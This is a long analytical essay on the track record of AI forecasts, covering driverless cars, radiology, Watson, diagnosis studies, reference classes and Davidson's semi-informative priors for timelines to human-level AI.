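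The disagreement is about whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose AI researchers double the efficiency of AI software, the improved AI then achieves half a doubling, the next version a quarter, and so on. The gains add up to two doublings, so efficiency levels off at four times its starting level. If each round instead produces as large a gain as the one before, efficiency keeps rising until something else stops it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed shows that AI is helping, but not how large the later gains would be with a fixed supply of compute, because Anthropic's supply was still growing.

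Erdil is much less pessimistic about deep learning than Hanson and Constantin were in 2016. Hanson thought it was useful mainly for a few large problems, and Constantin doubted that it could learn concepts. Erdil accepts that it will keep improving and doubts only that the improvement will be explosive. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

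## Driverless cars, radiology and other promised uses that came late

Pessimists often misjudged which tasks deep learning could do, while optimists more often misjudged how soon people would use it. They saw a machine do well in a test and expected it to take over the job within a few years. The best-known cases are driving and radiology, which both depend heavily on vision, where deep learning had its first big success.

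### Driverless cars

In the 2010s carmakers and technology companies set target years freely.

| Who and when | Promise | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Google's offshoot Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service | 2021 | Missed |
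| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

Driverless taxis have arrived, mostly through Waymo. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company operated in 14 cities by September 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

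The service is still small compared with the promises. Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, which Herger (2026) lists in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars, less than half a percent of the million Musk promised. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes it harder to earn a profit.

### Brooks's scorecards

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he recalls that when he made them, people thought truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026.

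In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared in mid-2026 that his second prediction, that driverless services would not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027, was safe. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold the next year. Waymo has since grown faster than he expected, but it would still have to more than triple to reach 50 cities by then.

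Brooks was much closer than the carmakers, but the form of his predictions helps him. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. He admits this about his predictions for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong".

Brooks also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. That looks too pessimistic. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) says anyone in San Diego or Tampa can hail a ride, and describes customers going to the beach or out for groceries. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" because people still help the cars. For example, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers close doors that passengers left open.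 This help affects the cost of the service and how well it copes with emergencies. But a taxi with nobody at the wheel is most of what the carmakers had promised.

Brooks had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI research, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) counts large language models as a success for this prediction, which is generous because they are deep networks too.

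His warnings of a downturn also came too early. After authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted him saying that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". Both AI and Waymo's service grew rapidly over the next two years.

### Why a good demonstration can come years before a dependable product

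Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing depends steeply on the reliability of each step:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

A machine that is 99% reliable at each step fails at a 100-step task nearly two times in three. Its makers can still film an excellent demonstration, because the chance that at least one of five attempts is flawless is about 90%. To build a product that works 99 times in 100, they have to make errors a hundred times rarer. The remaining errors also tend to come from unusual situations, for which engineers have few examples.

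In practice a single mistake doesn't have to ruin a task, because the machine may correct it or call for help. If a taxi made 100 decisions per trip and needed help with one in a thousand, it would need help on about one trip in ten. Waymo provided 51,000 rides a day in California in September. At that volume, its taxis would make nearly 5,000 calls a day, which a modest staff could handle if the calls were spread out.

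On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections.

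A rare event can also end a business. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

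In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past decade. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job openings, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

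Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He was partly right about that. By 2017 a network called CheXNet could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have now cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these detect one finding in one type of scan. In a 2024 survey, an estimated 48% of radiologists used AI, and in another survey a year later, only 19% of those who had started trying or using it reported a high degree of success.

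Part of the problem is that radiology models are less capable than their test scores suggest. Developers tend to train them on clear images with unambiguous diagnoses, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

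The law and insurance would slow the adoption of radiology software even if the software were better. Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Developers seeking approval for software that works without a doctor must show that the software will reject scans it can't read reliably. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm many patients.

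Reading scans is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that it took up 36% of their time, with the rest going to supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. If software did all the reading and the other work still grew in step with the number of scans, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64). Hospitals would then need just as many radiologists if demand rose by 56%. Such a rise is possible, since imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals replaced film with digital images that doctors could read much faster. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so software could replace much more of their work.

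Mammography had already shown that hospitals can adopt software too soon. The US Food and Drug Administration approved programs for spotting breast cancer in 1998, after they did well in trials, and Medicare later paid radiologists an extra $7 to use them. By 2010 software was checking about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In another trial, specialists using the software caught barely half of the cancers, compared with 68% for those without it. When the software gave no warning, its users seem to have assumed the image was clear. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

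### IBM Watson and cancer

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon promoted it as an adviser to cancer doctors. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it would use Watson in a campaign to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. The University of Texas audited the project after the centre had spent about $62 million on it. The system was not in clinical use and did not work with the hospital's new records software. The auditors examined contracts and spending, not the quality of Watson's advice.

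In 2018, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about a related product, Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the system made "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and doctors had trained it on a small number of invented patients. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

Quiz questions have short, agreed answers, but cancer doctors may disagree about a treatment and have to wait years to see whether it worked. Watson is therefore a clear case of a demonstration misleading its makers and customers. It is weaker evidence about deep learning, because the 2011 system relied mainly on older methods of searching text and weighing evidence.

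### Where use grew faster than forecasters expected

Programming is an exception to these delays. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost double what forecasters had expected, and software development became one of the main things customers paid for. Brooks, who is sceptical about most claims for language models, acknowledges "real progress" in coding assistants, though he calls the field narrow.

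Most of the obstacles in radiology are weaker in programming. A programmer needs no licence, and no insurer has to approve each line. Tests catch many errors within seconds, and a person can reject the rest before any customer sees them, so a tool that is right 80% of the time can still save work, though a taxi with that accuracy would be useless. Some programming, such as software for aircraft, is more like driving, and we should expect slower adoption there.

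Content moderation is another example. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. There are far too many posts for people to check, and wrongly deleting one usually does little harm.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The system or doctor starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. A language model with access to the case file supplies only the information requested, and makes up plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention. MAI-DxO has another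 language model play five roles, including one that ranks the likely diseases and one that argues against the top-ranked one.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. In a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and physicians in 47%.

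This result shows impressive capability, most of which came from general training. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 78.6% with only brief instructions. Adding the five roles raised that to 81.9% and cut the cost of tests by about 40%. Results were similar on the newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models had not just memorised the answers. The optimistic reading predicts that a general method would do this well in medicine.

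The study does not show that patients in a clinic would do better. The physicians were generalists working alone, while a hospital would send many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that none of the 304 patients was healthy, so they could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Suppose one patient in 100 has a serious disease, and a system detects 83% of those cases but raises a false alarm for 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag about 8 who were ill and 99 who were not. That could lead to many needless biopsies, as happened with mammography. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

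### Capability and adoption

Forecasting what a machine will be able to do is different from forecasting whether people will use it, because adoption also depends on price, law, insurance and habit. Brooks thinks many people wrongly assume that research, hype, deployment and economic change all happen at the same speed. Hinton forecast that AI would read scans better than people, but the advice he drew from this made sense only if AI would also be adopted for that work. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to consider feasibility, not adoption, when judging whether machines could take over an occupation. The survey's dates could therefore prove right while most people still had jobs.

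The late adoption of driverless cars and AI in radiology gives the pessimistic reading little support. If deep learning had succeeded mainly by copying the visual system, driving and radiology should have been among the first jobs to change, and programming among the last. Programming changed sooner, although nobody knew of a brain mechanism for programming that deep learning could copy. The damage an uncaught error can do explains this order much better.

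Limited capability also caused some of the delay. Radiology models that do worse on scans from another hospital have the weakness with unfamiliar cases that Marcus described in 2018. Driverless cars were late mainly because they didn't drive well enough, not because the law forbade them, so the carmakers were wrong about the technology as well as its adoption. But Waymo's engineers eventually built a working service, even though no one had discovered how the brain drives a car.

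Pessimists have a stronger case in care for the elderly. Brooks predicted that no robot would help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and by mid-2026 he had not seen a robot do even one of them repeatedly and reliably. The obstacle there is technical rather than legal, whereas in radiology the rule that a physician must make the final reading would keep people in the job even if the software never made a mistake.

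## How much weight a record of failed forecasts deserves

The pessimistic argument says we should doubt current forecasts of HLMI because past ones failed. One defense of this inference is that forecasters may be poor judges of their own field, so their forecasts deserve less weight. Another is that HLMI may be harder to build than it looks, so it is unlikely to come soon whatever anyone predicts.

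Learning that researchers are unreliable forecasters cancels the rise in probability that their prediction would otherwise cause, but it doesn't lower the probability any further. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a researcher then predicts that it will. If researchers make this prediction 80% of the time when HLMI is coming in that period and 40% of the time when it isn't, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises to about 18%. If they make it 60% of the time either way, the prediction carries no information, and the probability stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if researchers predicted HLMI more often when it isn't coming than when it is, and nobody has shown that they do.

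That leaves the question of where the 10% came from.

### Choosing a comparison class

One common way to weigh a record of failed forecasts is to use a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. But it is hard to decide which cases are comparable, and AI's history contains several possible sets that support different conclusions.

| Comparison class | Record | What it suggests about a forecast that HLMI is near |
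|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of HLMI whose dates have passed | All failed | Doubt it |
| Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions of 1957 | None clearly came true on time | Doubt it |
| Promises of widespread use, such as driverless taxis | Mostly years late | Expect people to adopt it slowly |
| Numerical forecasts of AI's abilities since 2022 | More often too cautious than too bold | Take it seriously |
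| Predictions that deep learning could not do a particular task | Many failed | Doubt the people who dismiss it |

No class of past forecasts matches today's in every respect. The expired forecasts of HLMI had the right target, but most concerned other technology and rested on a few demonstrations. The recent numerical forecasts concern the right technology and often rest on years of measurements, but they are about exam scores and software tasks. The HLMI forecasts are themselves a mixture because, as Open Philanthropy (2016) pointed out, they rarely define precisely what the machine must do.

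Judging forecasters by their own records doesn't avoid the problem, because skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over fully to AI. Superforecasters have excellent records on other subjects, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. But they badly underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad.

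The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several classes to estimate the chance that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070, and got results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold difference. These estimates concern danger rather than dates, but the method is the same. In the forum post *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view", which once meant reasoning from base rates, for many other kinds of argument. He recommends dropping the phrase and saying exactly what one is doing.

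### Karnofsky's count of false alarms

It also matters what counts as one case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If f out of n past cases failed, the chance that the next one fails is:

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers prevent certainty after only a few cases. Armstrong and Sotala's collection had 15 expired forecasts, all of them failures, which gives 16/17, or 94%. But many early forecasts came from a few researchers who knew one another and were impressed by the same programs. If their whole wave of optimism counts as one failure, the result is 2/3, or 67%.

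Karnofsky took the second approach in 2016. Relying on Muehlhauser's history, he identified at least one period in which researchers greatly overestimated the pace of progress, and conceded that he and his colleagues might well have believed them. But he found little sign of similar overconfidence after the mid-1970s, and he thought even the early forecasts might have been reasonable given what people knew. He still discounted researchers' claims somewhat because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, but he didn't think there had been enough false alarms to discount them much further.

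He was right that many failures with one cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. But his argument has a weakness. Muehlhauser found that few experts after 1973 discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility, and researchers who make no forecasts can't raise false alarms. Their silence shows caution, but it is little evidence of how well they would have judged the date. The record is also small, and its one big wave of optimism was wrong, which isn't reassuring either.

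Karnofsky also considered the objection that such an extreme event needs extraordinary evidence. He accepted this up to a point, but noted that the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the last 10,000 years, and the industrial revolution within the last 300. Transformations of that size are rare across human history but less so in recent centuries, so the strength of the objection again depends on the choice of comparison class.

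### The expert-systems boom as a precedent

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the present AI boom with a single earlier case, the much smaller expert-systems boom of the 1980s. At the 1980 meeting of AAAI, a leading AI conference, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. The number of papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985 by typical estimates, while companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024.

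Senator finds some similarities between expert systems and generative AI. Both created demand for specialised hardware. Many company projects disappointed in both periods, and Senator cites an MIT estimate that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. Expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work, so a program that made good diagnoses did little for a doctor's productivity. None of the four best-known firms that built expert systems for others still exists, but the technology survived as a feature of ordinary software, including Oracle's databases.

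According to Senator, a boom can end in disillusionment, as that one did; in realism, where expectations gradually settle around what the technology can do; or in "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator hopes for realism but does not rule out explosion.

The comparison is more useful for predicting what investors and customers will do than what AI will be able to do, a question Senator deliberately sets aside. Unlike expert systems, language models don't depend on hand-written rules, though they have other weaknesses. A financial bust wouldn't settle that question either, since the internet, which Senator gives as an example of explosion, transformed the world after the hype of the late 1990s collapsed. The fall in AI companies' shares in autumn 2026 is compatible with any of the three endings.

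### Which forecasts people publish and remember

The weight a record of failed forecasts deserves depends on how its forecasts were selected. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published, including that near dates are more urgent and that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share.

Record keepers can add to the distortion. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. A collection of AI forecasts listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor. Forecasts like Kapor's can also go missing without anyone making a mistake. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five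 who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably leave it out. A reader who collects forecasts from the books will find only the five for the first half of the century.

AI Impacts estimates, very roughly, that these biases make the median published date less than ten years too early. A larger bias may come from optimists choosing AI as a career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests this could make researchers' forecasts decades too early. The evidence is a gap of about twenty years between the median forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Some of the gap could reflect better knowledge, so twenty years is closer to an upper limit on this part of the bias than to an estimate of it.

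Surveys suffer less from these problems because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to take part in their survey. But no survey can remove the effect of optimists choosing to work in AI. Correcting for that might move a researcher's date from 2035 to 2045 or 2055, a big change for anyone making plans but much smaller than the pessimistic conclusion requires.

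People also remember bold forecasts better than careful ones. Simon's 1960 forecast about machines doing any work a man can do appears in many histories of AI. In a widely read paper of the same year, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together for about 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser, who quotes this, found that most early publications on AI contained no opinion on how fast the field would move towards human-level AI. Researchers who gave no opinion may have been more sceptical than Simon and had less reason to state their views.

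Anyone who looks for failed forecasts will find some, however rare they are. Alexander makes this point on Astral Codex Ten about the argument that AI must be safe because people once worried needlessly about coffee. A single chosen example shows only that such mistakes happen. He admits that his own side also relies on a single example when it cites Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Showing that AI forecasts resemble the worries about coffee, or that doubts about AI resemble Rutherford's, would require counting both kinds of error in a sample that wasn't picked to support either side.

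The class of expired HLMI forecasts has a further defect that careful sampling can't fix. HLMI has not arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed has failed. In 2026 the expired forecasts have a 100% failure rate whether HLMI will arrive in 2030 or in 2130, so we can't use the failure rate to tell which is more likely. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* observes that forecasters disagreed by decades. At most a few of them could be right, so many failures were certain whenever HLMI arrived. Their combined forecast might still be informative.

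A failed forecast was not necessarily unreasonable. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search for usable records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The search found little to learn from, largely because forecasters had been vague or had not said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but very overconfident if they were 90% confident. Nobody can now say how confident Good was in his guess of 1978.

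### What seventy years without success implies

The other defence of the pessimistic step is that HLMI must be hard because people have been trying and failing to build it since 1956. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculated how much this lack of success should lower expectations. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

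The simplest version treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains. Laplace's rule would seem to suit this, but with no trials on record it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, and it implies a 91% chance within ten. Nobody should have believed that about such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore lets the user choose the first-year chance, p. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is:

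1 / (n + 1/p)

AI research has now gone 70 years without success. If p, the chance of success in the first year, was 1/300, the chance for the next year is 1/(70 + 300), or 1/370, which is only 19% lower. If p was 1/2, the chance for the next year is 1/(70 + 2), or 1/72, which is 97% lower.

The difference comes from how surprising the failure was. Someone who started at 1/300 would have given an 81% chance that the first 70 years would pass without success, while someone who started at 1/2 would have given that a 1.4% chance. The person who started at 1/2 still has the higher estimate of success in the next ten years, at 12% compared with less than 3%. The long wait is strong evidence against the view that AGI would come quickly, but weak evidence against the view that it would take a long time. Davidson concludes that a very low estimate has to come mainly from a belief, held before the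 research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Most of the answer therefore depends on p, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with developments in other fields. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, and the median time taken was 75 years, slightly longer than AI has had so far. Because the list contains only successes, he also allowed for the failures it left out. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. Technologies that transform work and society appear so rarely that he thought p should be below 1/130. He chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

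A pessimist can argue for a larger drop from the same 70 years, because the size of the drop also depends on how firmly someone held the original estimate. A person who thought in 1956 that AGI would be either very easy or extremely hard should treat early failure as a strong sign that it is extremely hard. In Davidson's model, one setting that reflects this view lowers an initial estimate of 1/300 to 1/1,000 after 70 years, instead of 1/370. He considered drops of that size too large, because nobody had good grounds for ruling out intermediate levels of difficulty.

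An optimist can object that years are a poor measure of effort. Researchers in 1965 had almost no compute by today's standards, so their failure is weak evidence of what large networks can do. With his central assumptions, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he measured trials in calendar years, 8% when he used researchers' working years and 15% when he used growth in compute. He averaged several versions to get about 8%, but considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

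The model deliberately leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is progressing. A year in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis counts the same as a year in which nothing happens, because neither produces AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the model's near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were obviously far from AGI. Lowering the estimates for that reason is harder to justify in 2026. The model also assumes that the chance of success stays the same between trials, and small changes in the definition of AGI barely affect its results. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust after looking at the technology itself.

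### Weighing the two readings

Bayes' rule shows how to make that adjustment. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the optimistic reading over the pessimistic one by a ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the optimistic reading is right divided by the chance of seeing it if the pessimistic reading is right. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the method. Each assumes the evidence in the rows above it is already known.

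| Evidence | Chance if the optimistic reading is right | Chance if the pessimistic reading is right | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecasts of human-level AI fail | 85% | 95% | 0.9 |
| Networks learn to write and program from text | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| AI settles famous open problems in mathematics | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| AI still does badly at housework and much office work | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

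Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 3 on the optimistic reading, a probability of 25%. Multiplying by all four numbers gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Without the failed forecasts, the result would be 75%. The early failures make little difference because we would expect them under both readings. Deep learning could be a general method even if a 1965 computer couldn't match a person and the people programming it couldn't tell how much was missing.

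The failures seem to matter much more if each one counts separately. Ten failed forecasts, each multiplying the odds by 0.9, would reduce the final probability from 75% to about 50%. But counting them separately would be a mistake if they failed for the same reason, since those after the first few would add little new evidence.

The evidence about deep learning moves the odds much further, and the result depends on how unlikely that evidence was under the pessimistic reading. Darwiche, for example, could say that writing and theorem proving were two more functions simple enough to fit. Suppose the language models had a 30% chance under his version and the mathematics had a 20% chance. The final probability of the optimistic reading would then be 31%, or 33% without the failed forecasts. A pessimistic reading that allows for more successes loses less probability when they occur, but it also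 gives less reason to expect progress to stop.

The table omits other explanations, such as the view that AI advances fastest where a program can check the answers. That view predicts both AI's success in mathematics and its weakness at office work, so including it would lower the probability of both readings.

### Errors in either direction

People often respond to an unreliable forecast by assuming that nothing unusual will happen. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he says that many critics of Cotra's forecast committed it. They were right that her model could be wrong, but its largest error was underestimating progress.

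Doubting a forecast can make an early arrival of HLMI more likely. Suppose the forecast is a bell curve with a median of 2050 and a 10% chance of arrival before 2035. Someone who thinks the forecaster was overconfident might double the curve's width and keep the median. The chance of arrival before 2035 then rises to 26%, and so does the chance of arrival after 2065. If the same person also moves the median ten years later to correct for researchers' optimism, the chance of arrival before 2035 is about 14%, still higher than the original 10%.

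Errors in a model don't have to be symmetrical. Yudkowsky argued that HLMI could come sooner than Cotra expected, either because deep learning worked quickly or because someone found a better method, so a forecast that considers only one route will tend to be too late. The 1960s forecasts mostly overlooked obstacles, which tends to make a forecast too early. Alexander thinks people who understand how wrong they could be in both directions should want more evidence, including fallible forecasts, which he treats as reasons for small adjustments to a very uncertain view.

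AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is more critical of estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It argues that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves", and that nobody would accept an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years without asking for the evidence. This is a good reason to ask forecasters how they reached their numbers, but it doesn't support a low estimate, which also needs evidence.

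The journalist Dylan Matthews made this mistake in 2015. He attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and found many of them preoccupied with AI. He wrote an article for Vox criticising them for neglecting the world's poorest people in favour of a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

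He had relied on two rules of thumb, both of which would have served him well in 1965. The first was that if AI were about to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and they weren't. He has since decided that such institutions are worse at prediction than he thought, or less interested in it. The second was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism.

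Matthews now gives much more weight to the people he dismissed. He points out that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, were very accurate about 2025, except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews says investment is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

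One reason to be careful with this lesson is that Matthews works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long taken AI risk seriously. The people he remembers from the conference are also those who later became prominent, and he is choosing a comparison class after seeing the results. He mentions the Extropians, futurists whose predictions often went badly wrong. Some of the people who worried early about AI, including Yudkowsky, took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, so the record of "the AI people" depends on who counts as one of them.

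Matthews doesn't suggest believing everything AI forecasters say. He still doubts that robots directed by AI will be running factories in the desert any time soon. He is also extremely sceptical of predictions that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, but he now listens to the people who make them, which he would not have done in 2015.
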